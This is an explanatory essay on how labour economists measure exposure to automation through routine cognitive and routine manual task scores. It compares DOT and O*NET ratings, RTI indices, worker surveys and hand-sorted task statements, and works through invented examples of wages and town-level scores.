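# Routine cognitive and routine manual work: how exposure to automation is measured, and whether the two kinds predict different outcomes

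## What routine cognitive and routine manual work are, and why machines might replace them separately

Labour economists call work routine if it follows explicit rules closely enough for a machine to do it. Routine cognitive work involves handling information, as when a clerk checks ledger entries against receipts, while routine manual work involves handling objects, as when an operator feeds metal blanks into a press. Since the early 2000s, economists have used the amount of routine work in a job to estimate how much of the job computers and other machines could take over, and have compared these estimates with changes in employment and wages.

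Many of these studies add the two kinds of routine work together. An accounting program can do much of the clerk's work and a robot arm can feed the press, but neither can do the other's job. If different technologies, with different prices and histories, automate the two kinds of work, a town full of clerks and a town full of machine operators may have fared quite differently, and a single measure of routine work would hide the difference. If one technology automates both, or if workers move easily between the two kinds of job, a single measure hides much less.

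### Tasks, occupations and exposure

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a work activity that yields output, and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. For example, adding a column of figures is a task that draws on a worker's skill with numbers. An occupation, such as bookkeeper or truck driver, is a named group of jobs with broadly the same tasks, and almost every occupation involves several. A bookkeeper might enter invoices and also telephone suppliers about invoices that look wrong. Software that enters invoices removes part of this job, perhaps most of it, but the bookkeeper still has to call the suppliers.

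Exposure is how much of the work in an occupation, industry or place a technology could take over. Adoption is whether employers have actually bought the technology, which depends on cost as well as feasibility. Where the wages of clerks or operators are low enough, employers may keep paying people for decades to do a task that could be fully written down as rules.

### The two-by-two division

The usual classification comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which sorts tasks by whether a machine can do them by following programmed rules and whether they consist of processing information or of physical work. The paper is still a common starting point, and *Tasks at Work* (2026), a restatement of the task framework, lists it among the early works that used tasks to study inequality. The table gives two jobs for each combination, with the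 effect that the three economists expected computers to have.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Bookkeeper, bank teller. Computers replace much of the labour. | Physician making diagnoses, manager. Computers make the worker more productive. |
| **Manual** | Repetitive assembler, sorter of parts. Computer-controlled machines replace much of the labour. | Janitor, truck driver. Computers have little effect either way. |

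A task is non-routine when people can do it but cannot state the rules they follow. Autor and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cleaning offices is repetitive but non-routine, because the furniture and dirt are arranged differently in every room, and nobody has written down the rules for seeing an obstacle and stepping round it. A routine task may still demand care. Autor and colleagues count monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line as routine manual work.

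The boundary between routine and non-routine work depends on what machines can do at the time. In 2003 the three economists gave driving through city traffic and deciphering a scrawled cheque as examples of tasks that no set of programmed rules could perform. Machines now read handwriting, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. The boundary also depends on the surroundings. Herbert Simon, whose 1960 essay they credit with many of the same ideas, observed that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. Moving goods around a warehouse, for example, becomes routine when the warehouse has marked lanes and standard boxes. The classification describes what rule-following machines could do in the late twentieth century, so it is best suited to studying that period.

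Some occupations, such as cashier, don't fit a single category. Autor and colleagues group cashiers with bookkeepers and telephone operators as people who handle repetitive information, and adding up prices and recording sales fits that description. But cashiers also lift, scan and bag goods, which is repetitive physical work, and calm customers whose cards have failed, which is not routine. At a self-checkout till, these tasks are divided. Software totals the bill and takes the payment, the customer lifts and scans the goods, and an attendant handles the exceptions. A machine can replace much of a job without doing all of it. Cash machines took over many of the functions of bank tellers although, according to the 2003 paper, they can neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation while counting out change.

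Researchers therefore usually score each occupation separately on each kind of task, so a cashier's job can count as partly routine cognitive and partly routine manual.

### What cheaper computers do in the original theory

Autor and colleagues built their theory on three assumptions. Computer capital, meaning the computing equipment and programs that firms buy, replaces people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones. Routine and non-routine tasks are imperfect substitutes, so that no amount of filing makes up for a missing lawyer. And more routine input makes non-routine work more productive, as when a thorough bibliographic search improves legal research. In symbols, output Q is

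Q = (R + C)^(1−β) · N^β

where R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between zero and one that gives the share of the value of output going to non-routine labour. R and C enter as a sum, so one unit of computer capital does exactly the work of one unit of routine labour. Each unit of computer capital costs ρ (the Greek letter rho), and this price falls over time for reasons outside the model. The fall was very large: the paper cites an estimate that the real price of computing power had dropped more than a trillion-fold.

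An employer who can buy a unit of routine work from a machine for ρ will not pay a person more than ρ for it, so the routine wage equals ρ and falls one for one with it. As routine work gets cheaper, firms use more of it. Each 1 per cent fall in ρ raises the ratio of total routine input to non-routine labour by about 1/β per cent. Because non-routine workers have more routine input to work with, their wage rises relative to the routine wage by the same percentage. Every worker in the model can do some of both kinds of task and chooses the kind that pays them more, so those who were earning only slightly more in routine work switch to non-routine work. The economy uses more routine work than before, although fewer people do it, because the added computer capital more than replaces their work.

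The model assumes for convenience that computers and routine workers are perfect substitutes, but the argument requires only that computers replace routine labour more readily than non-routine labour. Although the paper distinguishes routine cognitive from routine manual work, its formal model combines them in R, with one kind of capital and one price. This simplification matters more than perfect substitution for anyone comparing clerks with machine operators.

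The theory also links exposure to adoption. All industries face the same ρ, but an industry with a small β, meaning a lot of routine work, gains more when ρ falls and should buy more computer capital. Autor and colleagues tested this in 140 American industries by comparing the routine share of each industry's total task input in 1960 with its rank in computer use in 1997. Computer use was probably close to zero in every industry in 1960. An industry whose routine share was ten percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 points higher in 1997, which meant that roughly 13 percentage points more of its workers used a computer on the job.

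The estimate is very unlikely to be due to chance (a coefficient of 1.85 with a standard error of 0.48), but the 1960 routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries. Adoption was measured with a survey that asked people whether they used a computer directly at work. The survey counted desktop terminals and personal computers but excluded electronic cash registers and hand-held devices. A supermarket could therefore put scanners on every till, or a factory could install programmed welding machines, without adding much to its recorded computer use. Because the routine share added the cognitive and manual scores together, the test cannot show which of them led industries to adopt computers.

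### Two kinds of capital: an illustration

Giving each kind of routine work its own capital takes only a small change to the theory. The numbers in the following example are invented, and no study has estimated them. Let output be

Q = 40 · N^(1/2) · (A + S)^(1/4) · (B + M)^(1/4)

N is again non-routine labour. A is the work of clerks, and S is software that does the same work. B is the work of machine operators, and M is industrial machinery that does the same work. Half the value of output goes to non-routine labour and a quarter to each routine input. The 40 only scales the wages to round numbers.

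The economy has 100 non-routine workers, 60 clerks and 60 operators. At the start, software and machinery each cost $10 per unit of work, where a unit is what one clerk or operator does in an hour. Because firms compete, clerks and operators also earn $10 an hour, and non-routine workers earn $20. Each hour, firms use 100 units of routine clerical work and 100 units of routine manual work, so software supplies 40 of the clerical units and machinery supplies 40 of the manual units. Output is worth $4,000 an hour.

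Now the price of software falls to $6.40, while machinery still costs $10. Suppose that everyone stays in the same job at first. The clerks' wage falls to $6.40, because firms can buy software to do the same work at that price. The operators' wage stays at $10, because the machinery that can replace them is no cheaper. Non-routine workers have more clerical work to draw on, so their wage rises to $25. Output rises to $5,000.

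Now suppose people can move into non-routine work, and that in each routine group 20 people could produce 0.35 units of it in an hour and the other 40 could produce 0.2. Under the old wages, even the abler 20 would have earned only $7 an hour by moving, so nobody did. Under the new wages they can earn $8.75, which is more than a clerk's $6.40 but less than an operator's $10. So 20 clerks leave and every operator stays, although the two groups are equally able. The other 40 clerks stay because they would earn only $5 in non-routine work. Firms now use 209 units of clerical work, up from 100, and software does 169 of them.

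The operators' pay stays the same even though output grows. The larger output requires 134 units of routine manual work instead of 100, but firms get the extra units from machines at the unchanged price of $10. This result depends on the example's assumptions. If machines could not do the operators' work, the extra demand would raise operators' wages. If cheap software let firms redesign production to need less physical handling, the operators could lose too. Cheaper software hurts clerks in all these versions, but it can help or hurt routine manual workers.

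The table sets these results beside two further cases, in which the separation between the channels breaks down.

| Case | Clerks | Operators | Non-routine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 at $10 | 60 at $10 | 100 at $20 |
| Cheaper software, nobody moves | 60 at $6.40 | 60 at $10 | 100 at $25 |
| Cheaper software, people can move into non-routine work | 40 at $6.40 | 60 at $10 | 120 at $25 per unit of work |
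| One cheaper machine does both kinds of routine work | 40 at $6.40 | 40 at $6.40 | 140 at $31.25 per unit of work |
| Cheaper software, clerks can become operators | none | 120 at $10 | 100 at $25 |

A researcher who counted only "routine workers" in the third row would find that their number had fallen from 120 to 100, or by 17 per cent. The total would be right, but the researcher would miss that the number of clerks fell by a third and the number of operators did not change.

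### When the two channels merge

Suppose that a single machine can do both the clerk's work and the operator's, and that its price falls from $10 to $6.40. A warehouse robot that picks an item and updates the stock record in the same movement comes close to this. Autor and colleagues trace the computer back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which also combined the two kinds of work by reading a pattern from punched cards and weaving it into cloth. With a single machine, both routine wages fall to $6.40 and 20 people leave each group. The model with two kinds of capital reduces to the original one with β equal to one half. Exposure to either kind of routine work predicts the same loss, so there is no benefit to measuring them separately. Two distinct machines would produce the same result if their prices fell in step, which could happen if cheap processors were the main reason for both declines.

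The channels can also merge when workers can switch jobs. Suppose again that only software becomes cheaper, but that every clerk is just as good at operating a machine. No clerk will accept $6.40 when an operator's job pays $10. All 60 clerks become operators, firms cut their machinery from 40 units to 5, and every routine worker earns $10. Someone looking only at wages would conclude that cheap software had not affected clerks in particular, even though clerical jobs had disappeared and the number of operators had doubled.

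The outcome is this extreme only because the example treats people and machines as perfect substitutes, so the newcomers replace machinery without lowering the operators' pay. If people and machines were weaker substitutes, some clerks would stay in clerical work. Those who moved would tend to lower operators' wages unless output grew enough to absorb them, and both groups would share any loss. In either case, similar wage effects could result from workers moving between the two kinds of routine work, so they do not establish that a single technology affects both. Employment in each kind of work is better evidence, and if it leads to a different conclusion than wages do, mobility is one possible explanation.

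### The case for keeping the two kinds apart, and the case for merging them

History gives some support to the idea that different machines replace the two kinds of work. Machines have been replacing repetitive manual labour since the Industrial Revolution, and Autor and colleagues see computer-controlled machinery as continuing that trend and perhaps accelerating it. In contrast, the advanced technologies of the nineteenth century created a great deal of record-keeping and sharply increased the demand for clerks, because no machine of the time could store information and act on it. Computers can, so they both added to the volume of clerical work and made it possible to automate that work. By 1960 factories had been mechanising for well over a century, but offices had barely begun. Autor and colleagues also found that, within occupations, growing computer use went with less routine cognitive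 work but not with less routine manual work, which hints that office computers acted mainly on office work.

The two kinds of work are also concentrated in different industries. Machine operators and assemblers work mostly in manufacturing, while clerks and cashiers work in banks, insurers, shops and government offices, as well as the front offices of factories. Shocks to manufacturing, such as import competition, therefore affect routine manual work more, regardless of automation. This is a reason to measure the two separately, but also to be cautious about blaming automation for job losses, since a place that lost routine manual jobs may have lost them to foreign producers rather than robots.

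The two kinds of routine work are also distributed differently between men and women. Autor and Price score the task content of jobs on a scale where 50 was the average for all American workers in 1960. In their figures for 2009, men and women had similar scores for routine cognitive work (40.3 for men and 36.9 for women), but women scored much higher for routine manual work (55.6 against 36.2). This is probably partly because the routine manual measure is based on finger dexterity. Sewing and packing require it, but so did some office jobs, such as running a machine that tabulated punched cards. The measure therefore includes some clerical work along with factory work, so having two separate measures does not guarantee two cleanly separated groups of workers.

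Routine cognitive and routine manual work can also differ in how easily employers can move them to another country or another firm. Autor and Price note that employers may send routine tasks electronically to low-wage workers abroad instead of automating them. This is easy with data entry, where the material is already a file. Repetitive assembly can also move abroad, but only if the parts, equipment and finished goods are transported too. Contracting out within a country is similar. A small company can buy a few hours of bookkeeping a month from a local accountant, but the person who tends its packing machine generally has to be where the machine is. When clerks disappear from a firm's payroll, software may have replaced them or somebody else may be doing the work, and researchers cannot tell which from exposure measures alone.

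Autor and Price observe, however, that research after 2003 tended to combine routine cognitive and routine manual work, and there were sensible reasons to do so. The theory had only one routine input, and the expected effect was the same for both kinds. Lewandowski (2022), in *Global distribution of non routine work*, still marks both as easy to automate. Many economists also wanted to explain why middle-paid jobs were shrinking while jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale grew. Bookkeepers and assembly workers both tend to earn middle wages, so their combined number is what matters for that question.

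Another reason to combine the two scores is that each is a rough proxy. If both reflect the same underlying susceptibility to automation, averaging them cancels some of the error. When the scores rise and fall together across occupations, it is also hard to separate their effects in a regression that includes both, and the estimates may be too imprecise to use.

Averaging the two routine scales loses more information the more their patterns differ, and in the 2009 figures it loses a considerable amount. On Autor and Price's composite of the two scales, women stood at 41.7 and men at 38.6. That difference of about three points hides a gap of more than nineteen points in routine manual work and a small gap in the opposite direction in routine cognitive work.

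## How occupations are scored for each kind of routine work

No government agency measures how much rule-based work an occupation contains, so economists use a few ratings from official descriptions of occupations as stand-ins for routine cognitive and routine manual work. Governments compile these descriptions mainly for job placement and careers advice. The choice of ratings determines how the two kinds of work are distinguished, and researchers have distinguished them differently.

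### Two ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles

The US Employment Service published the first Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) in 1939 and last revised it in 1991. Its analysts rated more than 12,000 job titles on 44 characteristics, including training time, physical demands and the aptitudes the work requires. For their 2003 study, Autor and colleagues used the 1977 and 1991 editions and picked one rating to represent each of five kinds of task.

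*Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content...* (Mihaylov and Tijdens, 2019) describes these choices. The rating for routine cognitive work was how far a job requires people to work within set limits, tolerances or standards. The rating for routine manual work was finger dexterity, the ability to move the fingers and handle small objects. The three non-routine ratings were the mathematics a job needs (analytic work), responsibility for directing and planning activities (interactive work), and the ability to move the hands and feet in response to what one sees (non-routine manual work).

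Both ratings are plausible measures of routine work. A clerk who reconciles accounts must meet standards set by someone else, and a person who packs eggs, one of the 2003 paper's examples of routine manual work, needs quick fingers. But neither rating measures whether anyone could write down the rules for the job, and neither applies only to cognitive or only to manual work. A machinist who grinds parts to a hundredth of a millimetre works within set tolerances just as a bookkeeper works to set standards, so factory work can also score high on the cognitive rating.

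Finger dexterity ratings are high not only for some office work but also for work that is not routine at all, such as surgery. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne (2017), who estimated the probability that computers would take over each of 702 American occupations, included finger dexterity among nine obstacles to automation. The same ability therefore counts towards exposure in one study and against it in another. Both uses make some sense, since factories employed people with nimble fingers on repetitive work partly because machines handled small objects badly. A high rating may identify repetitive jobs without showing which of them were easiest to automate.

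### The O*NET composites

The Occupational Information Network (O*NET) replaced the DOT in 1998. It describes more than 900 occupations on hundreds of scales. The US Department of Labor updates part of it every quarter, but some occupations get new ratings less often than others. Mihaylov and Tijdens remark that, with so many scales to choose from, there are nearly as many versions of the task measures as papers. The standard version, from *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011) by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, uses three items for each kind of routine work.

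| Routine cognitive | Routine manual |
|---|---|
| Importance of repeating the same tasks | Pace set by the speed of equipment |
| Importance of being exact or accurate | Controlling machines and processes |
| Structured rather than unstructured work | Time spent making repetitive motions |

Acemoglu and Autor add the three ratings in each column and standardise the sum to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so an occupation with a routine manual score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average. They reverse the rating for structure before adding it, because high values mean more freedom to decide one's own tasks and priorities.

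The manual items are closer to routine work than finger dexterity is. Machine pacing and repetitive motion, for example, describe a press operator's work well. The three cognitive items describe a clerk's work less well because none is specifically about information. *Putting Tasks to the Test* (Autor and Handel, 2013) lists the cognitive items as consecutive questions in O*NET's work context questionnaire, and O*NET groups them under the heading of routine versus challenging work.

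The question about repetition covers physical activities, such as key entry, as well as mental ones, such as checking a ledger. So a press operator can truthfully answer that repetition is extremely important, which raises the operator's cognitive score. A data-entry clerk makes repetitive motions for much of the day, which raises the clerk's manual score.

### From scores to task shares

A standardised score compares occupations on one kind of task, but it does not show how large a part that kind plays in the job. A surgeon's work may be more exacting than a cashier's and yet consist mostly of other things. Aaronson and Phelan (2017), in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs*, therefore turn the scores into shares. They start from six composites by Acemoglu and Autor, two routine and four non-routine. Standardised scores are often negative, so for each kind of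 task they first subtract the lowest score found in any occupation. They then divide each result by the sum of all six:

share of task k in occupation j = (T_jk − min_k) / Σ_q (T_jq − min_q)

Here T_jk is the score of occupation j on task k, min_k is the lowest score on that task among all occupations, and the sum runs over the six kinds of task. The table shows the calculation for cashiers. The two routine shares come from Aaronson and Phelan, but the scores and the other four shares are invented to fit them.

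| Kind of task | Score | Lowest score in any occupation | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | 1.04 | −2.10 | 3.14 | 31.4% |
| Routine manual | 0.10 | −1.60 | 1.70 | 17.0% |
| Non-routine cognitive, analytical | −1.30 | −2.10 | 0.80 | 8.0% |
| Non-routine cognitive, interpersonal | −1.20 | −2.30 | 1.10 | 11.0% |
| Non-routine manual, physical | −0.24 | −1.60 | 1.36 | 13.6% |
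| Non-routine manual, interpersonal | −0.50 | −2.40 | 1.90 | 19.0% |
| Total | | | 10.00 | 100% |

The cashiers' 31.4 per cent depends on the other five scores and on the least routine occupation in the data, and is not a share of their working hours. If an occupation with a routine cognitive score of −3.10 were added to the list, the difference for cashiers would become 4.14 and the total 11.00. Their routine cognitive share would rise to 37.6 per cent and their routine manual share would fall to 15.5 per cent, although nothing about cashiers had changed. Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation*, found such an outlier in street sellers, who had unusually low scores on the O*NET cognitive composite.

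It therefore means little if a job's cognitive share is larger than its manual share, and it is safer to compare each share with the average for that kind of task. Among occupations paying less than 1.75 times the minimum wage, Aaronson and Phelan's averages were 24.1 per cent for routine cognitive work and 15.1 per cent for routine manual work. Cashiers were far above the first average and only a little above the second. Hotel desk clerks were more clearly routine cognitive, at 28.7 per cent cognitive and 8.8 per cent manual, and people who press clothes were more clearly routine manual, at 22.1 and 29.3 per cent.

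### Single indices of routine work

Many studies use one number, routine task intensity (RTI), in place of two shares. In the version that David Autor and David Dorn (2013) made popular, it is

RTI = ln R − ln A − ln M

where R is the routine content of an occupation with both kinds merged, A is its abstract content (analytical and interpersonal work), M is its non-routine manual content, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling R while leaving the rest alone adds 0.69 to the index.

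Suppose a clerk's job scores 8 for routine cognitive work and 2 for routine manual work, while a machine operator's scores 2 and 8. Both jobs average 5. If both also have A = 2 and M = 1, they have the same RTI, ln 5 − ln 2 − ln 1, or 0.92. It is more realistic to assume that the clerk's job needs little physical coordination (M = 0.5) and the operator's needs more (M = 2). The clerk's RTI then rises to 1.61 and the operator's falls to 0.22, only because their non-routine work differs. A ranking by RTI can therefore put office work above factory work even when both contain the same amount of routine work.

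Other indices are also called RTI but use different formulas. Mihaylov and Tijdens add the two routine shares and subtract the three non-routine ones, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Lewandowski and colleagues leave out all manual work. Two studies that report an effect of RTI may therefore have measured different things.

David Deming used a simpler measure in research on social skills. It averages two questions from the 1998 edition of O*NET, the one about repeating physical or mental activities and another about how automated the job is. The measure cannot separate routine cognitive from routine manual work, because both questions apply equally to a typing pool and a bottling line. The automation question also partly measures adoption, since the answer depends on what machines in the workplace already do. A control-room operator in a highly automated plant may spend the day on faults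 that machines cannot handle, but the job would still get a high rating on that question.

### Asking workers directly

Surveys can measure the tasks of individual workers instead of giving everyone in an occupation the same score. Autor and Handel used a survey of American workers, with 1,333 people in their main analysis. Their routine scale combines the share of the day a person spends on short, repetitive tasks with the absence of face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers and trainees. They designed it to cover both kinds of routine work. Clerical and production workers had similar average scores, 0.57 and 0.52 on the standardised scale, although their work has little in common.

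Lewandowski and colleagues used surveys from 47 countries, run by the OECD, the World Bank and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. They searched the questionnaires for the combination of questions whose occupational averages best matched the O*NET composites in the United States. For routine cognitive work, they chose three: being unable to change the order of one's tasks, filling in forms at least monthly, and never giving speeches or presentations. The occupational averages correlated at 0.55 with the O*NET cognitive composite, the weakest match among their four task measures.

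The surveys shared only one question on physical work, about whether the job involves working physically for long periods. Lewandowski and colleagues could not use it to separate routine from non-routine manual work, so their data contain no measure of routine manual work. Yet machine operators and assemblers scored high on their routine task intensity (RTI) index, which is built from cognitive items alone. Lewandowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the index captures routine work in general. This overlap is a problem for comparing the two kinds, because an assembler who has to do the steps in a fixed order and never gives a presentation scores higher on routine cognitive work without handling any information.

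### Sorting task statements by hand

Mihaylov and Tijdens used the 3,264 task statements that the International Labour Organization publishes for 427 occupations. They classed a task as routine if computer-controlled technology could replace the worker doing it, and then decided whether it required mainly cognitive or manual skills. An occupation's routine cognitive score is the number of its tasks they assigned to that class, divided by the total number of assignments for the occupation. All five tasks of data-entry clerks were routine cognitive, so their score is 1. Pawnbrokers also had five routine cognitive tasks, but one of these was also assigned to an analytic class, which made six assignments and a score of 5/6, or 0.83.

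This procedure separates cognitive from manual work more clearly. Only six of the 3,264 statements went into both routine classes. Running a machine on the factory floor is routine manual, but running several machines from a computer terminal in a control room is routine cognitive. Sorting mail is manual, while sorting documents for filing is cognitive. As factories adopt computer controls, some production work therefore changes from routine manual to routine cognitive, even though the product and the purpose of the job stay the same.

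The next table compares the hand-sorted scores with Aaronson and Phelan's O*NET shares. The two classifications define occupations slightly differently. The last row, for example, pairs the American category of maids and housekeeping cleaners with an international category of cleaners in offices and hotels.

| Occupation | O*NET routine cognitive share | O*NET routine manual share | Hand-sorted tasks |
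|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 31.4% | 17.0% | 87% routine cognitive |
| Sewing machine operators | 27.4% | 24.0% | At least 87% routine manual |
| Hand packers | 23.8% | 17.7% | 100% routine manual |
| Cleaners | 25.3% | 21.1% | 100% non-routine manual |

The two methods broadly agree about cashiers but disagree completely about cleaners, whose O*NET shares are above the low-wage average for both kinds of routine work. Cleaning is non-routine by the original definition, so the hand-sorted score is better. Sewing machine operators also have an above-average routine cognitive share in the O*NET data, probably because their work is repetitive and exact.

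Hand-sorting also has weaknesses. Occupations have fewer than eight task statements on average, and each statement counts equally, however much of the working day the task takes. Mihaylov and Tijdens also judged tasks by the technology of their own time, so they counted translating documents and writing business letters as routine, though no machine could do either well in the 1980s. Their scores therefore describe exposure in the late 2010s and are less suitable for explaining job losses in earlier decades.

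### Words in advertisements and scores from language models

Job advertisements from different years can show how jobs changed, because each describes the work at the time it was placed. Economists have scored American newspaper advertisements by counting words that belong to each kind of task. For their main word lists, they used a classification that Alexandra Spitz-Oener (2006) developed for German worker surveys. It treats calculating, bookkeeping, correcting texts and measuring lengths or temperatures as routine cognitive tasks, and operating or equipping machines as routine manual tasks.

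This method separates cognitive from manual work by the words used in job advertisements, so it may classify an inspector who measures steel rods as cognitive and an office worker who operates a copying machine as manual. Employers also tend to leave out duties that applicants will take for granted, and many of these are probably routine. Changes in word counts may partly reflect changes in how employers write advertisements.

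Language models can sort task statements far faster than people can. Researchers have scored exposure to AI by running all 18,796 task statements in O*NET, each with its occupation, through the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Such a prompt does not separate the two kinds of routine work unless researchers include that distinction in it. Comparing several models helps catch erratic answers, but models that learned from similar text may share a mistake, such as assuming that anyone with "clerk" in their job title does routine work.

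### Exactness, repetition and rules

The O*NET composites have probably been the most influential of these measures, so it matters whether their cognitive items capture work that follows explicit rules. Mihaylov and Tijdens tested the items on dental hygienists, who scrape and polish the teeth of patients who move and differ from one another. No machine does this work by following a program. Yet 98 per cent of the hygienists in O*NET's survey rated exactness as very or extremely important, and 99 per cent said the same of repetition.

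The exactness rating seems to measure how much a mistake matters more than whether the work follows rules. A payroll clerk and a hygienist must both be accurate, but only the clerk's accuracy comes from applying a formula. The repetition rating has a similar fault. Among cleaners, 38 per cent rated repetition as extremely important and 37 per cent as not important at all, which suggests that people understand the question differently. One cleaner may be thinking of making beds all morning and another of how every room is different.

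The item on structured work looks more promising, since a person who follows explicit rules has little to decide. The hygienists' replies fit this better, as only 21 per cent reported limited freedom to set their own tasks and priorities, while 60 per cent had some freedom and 19 per cent had a lot. But a manager can restrict workers' freedom for reasons unrelated to rules, as when a care home fixes the order in which its staff visit residents. Together, the three items probably identify many clerical jobs correctly but also give high scores to careful, repetitive work that machines cannot do.

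Different measures agree more closely on routine manual work than on routine cognitive work. Mihaylov and Tijdens compared their own scores with the O*NET composites and with scores that Katharina Dengler, Britta Matthes and Wiebke Paulus (2014) made by sorting about 6,700 job requirements in a German database. Across 353 occupations, correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 for routine manual work and from 0.36 to 0.57 for routine cognitive work. The two lowest cognitive correlations both involved O*NET.

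This does not prove that O*NET is less accurate. The Dutch and German teams both sorted written descriptions using similar rules, so their results may agree because they share assumptions. Converting American occupations to the international classification also introduced errors. Random error in a measure usually shrinks its estimated effect, so given the weak agreement on routine cognitive scores, a study could find a weaker effect for routine cognitive work only because it measured that work less accurately.

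### How closely the two kinds go together

In Aaronson and Phelan's data, occupations that score high on one kind of routine work mostly do not score high on the other, so measuring the two separately adds information. The correlation between the two shares was 0.21 among the lowest-paid occupations and 0.23 across all the occupations they studied, which pay up to six times the minimum wage. Squaring these numbers gives about 0.05, so an occupation's routine manual share accounts for only about a twentieth of the variation in its routine cognitive share. The correlation across towns can be quite different from the correlation across occupations, because each town contains many occupations.

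Measurement error can also lower the correlation. If random error made up half the variance in each share, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.2. The actual amounts of routine cognitive and routine manual work could therefore be more closely related than the measured shares are.

Mihaylov and Tijdens's comparison shows how the answer changes with the measure. The table below covers the same 353 occupations, weighted by Dutch employment in 2017. Its last column shows how well each method separates routine manual work from other physical work.

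| Source of scores | Correlation of routine cognitive with routine manual | Correlation of routine manual with non-routine manual |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET composites | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| German job requirements | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Hand-sorted task statements | −0.12 | −0.07 |

None of the three methods gives a strong correlation between the two kinds of routine work. The negative correlations arise partly because both sorting methods produce shares that add up to one, so more of one kind leaves less room for the other.

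The 0.77 correlation between routine manual and non-routine manual scores in the O*NET data is more troubling. It suggests that the routine manual composite may be measuring physical work with machines in general as much as repetitive work that follows rules. If a regression finds job losses in occupations with high routine manual scores but doesn't control for non-routine manual work, those losses could reflect a decline in physical work of all sorts.

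### Differences and changes within occupations

The scores described so far, except those based on worker surveys and dated job advertisements, treat each occupation as one fixed set of tasks. Workers' own accounts suggest that this is only roughly accurate. Lewandowski and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the variation in routine cognitive work among American workers was between people in the same narrow occupation, as was 83 per cent of the variation in physical work. Some of this variation must be noise, because each measure uses only a few yes-or-no answers.

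Autor and Handel obtained a smaller figure with a different survey. Occupation accounted for a little under half of the variation in their routine scale, and even this is probably too high, since they divided 1,333 workers among 241 occupations. They also found that women did somewhat more routine work than men with the same education in the same occupation, a difference that an occupation score misses because it assigns both the same amount.

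To test whether such differences were more than noise, Autor and Handel compared them with wages. Among people in the same occupation, those who did more abstract work earned more and those who did more physical work earned less, so the survey replies contain information about jobs. The evidence for the routine scale was weaker. Workers one standard deviation higher on it earned about 10 per cent less after controlling only for their other tasks, but within occupations the gap shrank to about 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

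Occupations also differ greatly between countries in how routine they are. Lewandowski and colleagues ranked occupations by RTI within each country, once using local survey answers and once using American O*NET scores. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.7 to 0.8 in the richest countries but only 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest. American scores are therefore a doubtful guide to which jobs are routine in poorer countries such as Kenya or Laos.

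The tasks within an occupation also change over time. Suppose an office employs 100 secretaries who spend 60 per cent of their time on routine cognitive work. New software takes over much of this work, and a few years later the office has 80 secretaries who spend 40 per cent of their time on it. Routine cognitive work has fallen from the equivalent of 60 full-time jobs to 32, a fall of 47 per cent. A researcher who still uses the original score of 60 per cent would count 48 jobs and report a fall of only 20 per cent.

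In the newspaper advertisements, a large share of the overall shift in routine and non-routine tasks took place within occupations rather than through some occupations growing relative to others. Autor and colleagues found that, within occupations, computer use was linked to a decline only in routine cognitive work, so fixed scores may miss more of the change in offices than in factories.

Fixed scores cause less error when a study uses them only to measure exposure at the start. The secretaries' 60 per cent is then the right number, if it describes the job before the software arrived. But if automation removes routine tasks from the jobs it affects most, those jobs look less routine afterwards. A researcher who scored 1980 occupations with O*NET ratings from the 2000s would then understate exposure where machines had taken over the most work. The 1977 DOT avoids this problem, but its users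 have to use finger dexterity as their measure of routine manual work.

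## From occupation scores to measures for industries and places

Governments count new businesses, and much of employment, by industry or by area. To relate these figures to routine work, researchers have to turn occupation scores into a score for each industry or area. In American studies, the area is usually a commuting zone, a group of counties that forms one local labour market. The US mainland has 722 of them.

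### Averages and cutoffs

One way to score a place is to average the scores of its occupations, weighting each by the number of people who work in it. The other is to pick a cutoff, treat every occupation above it as routine, and calculate what share of the workers are in those occupations. In symbols,

average score of place c = Σ_j s_jc · T_j

routine share of place c = Σ_j s_jc · 1[T_j > T*]

where s_jc is the share of the place's workers in occupation j, T_j is that occupation's score and T* is the cutoff. The term 1[…] equals one if the score is above the cutoff and zero if it is not.

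The two methods can rank places differently. The table describes two invented towns, Alder and Birch, with 1,000 workers each.

| Occupation | Routine cognitive score | Workers in Alder | Workers in Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 2.0 | 50 | 250 |
| Cashiers | 1.0 | 350 | 50 |
| Machine operators | 0.3 | 100 | 400 |
| Teachers and managers | −1.0 | 500 | 300 |

Alder's average is (50 × 2.0 + 350 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.3 − 500 × 1.0) / 1,000, or −0.02. The same calculation for Birch gives 0.37, so Birch looks more routine. If the top third of occupations nationally are those scoring above 0.4, clerks and cashiers count as routine. They make up 40 per cent of workers in Alder but only 30 per cent in Birch, so Alder looks more routine on this measure. If the cutoff were 0.2, machine operators would count too, and Birch would lead again by 70 per cent to 50.

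Averaging occupation scores makes sense only if a step from 0 to 1 on the scale means as much as a step from 1 to 2, which is hard to defend when the scale comes from people's ratings of how important repetition is. A cutoff requires only that occupations be ranked correctly, but it treats a machine operator just below the cutoff the same as a teacher. The better choice also depends on how automation proceeds. A high cutoff should predict losses well if machines eliminate only the most routine jobs, whereas the average should do better if they take a little work from every job in proportion to its routine content.

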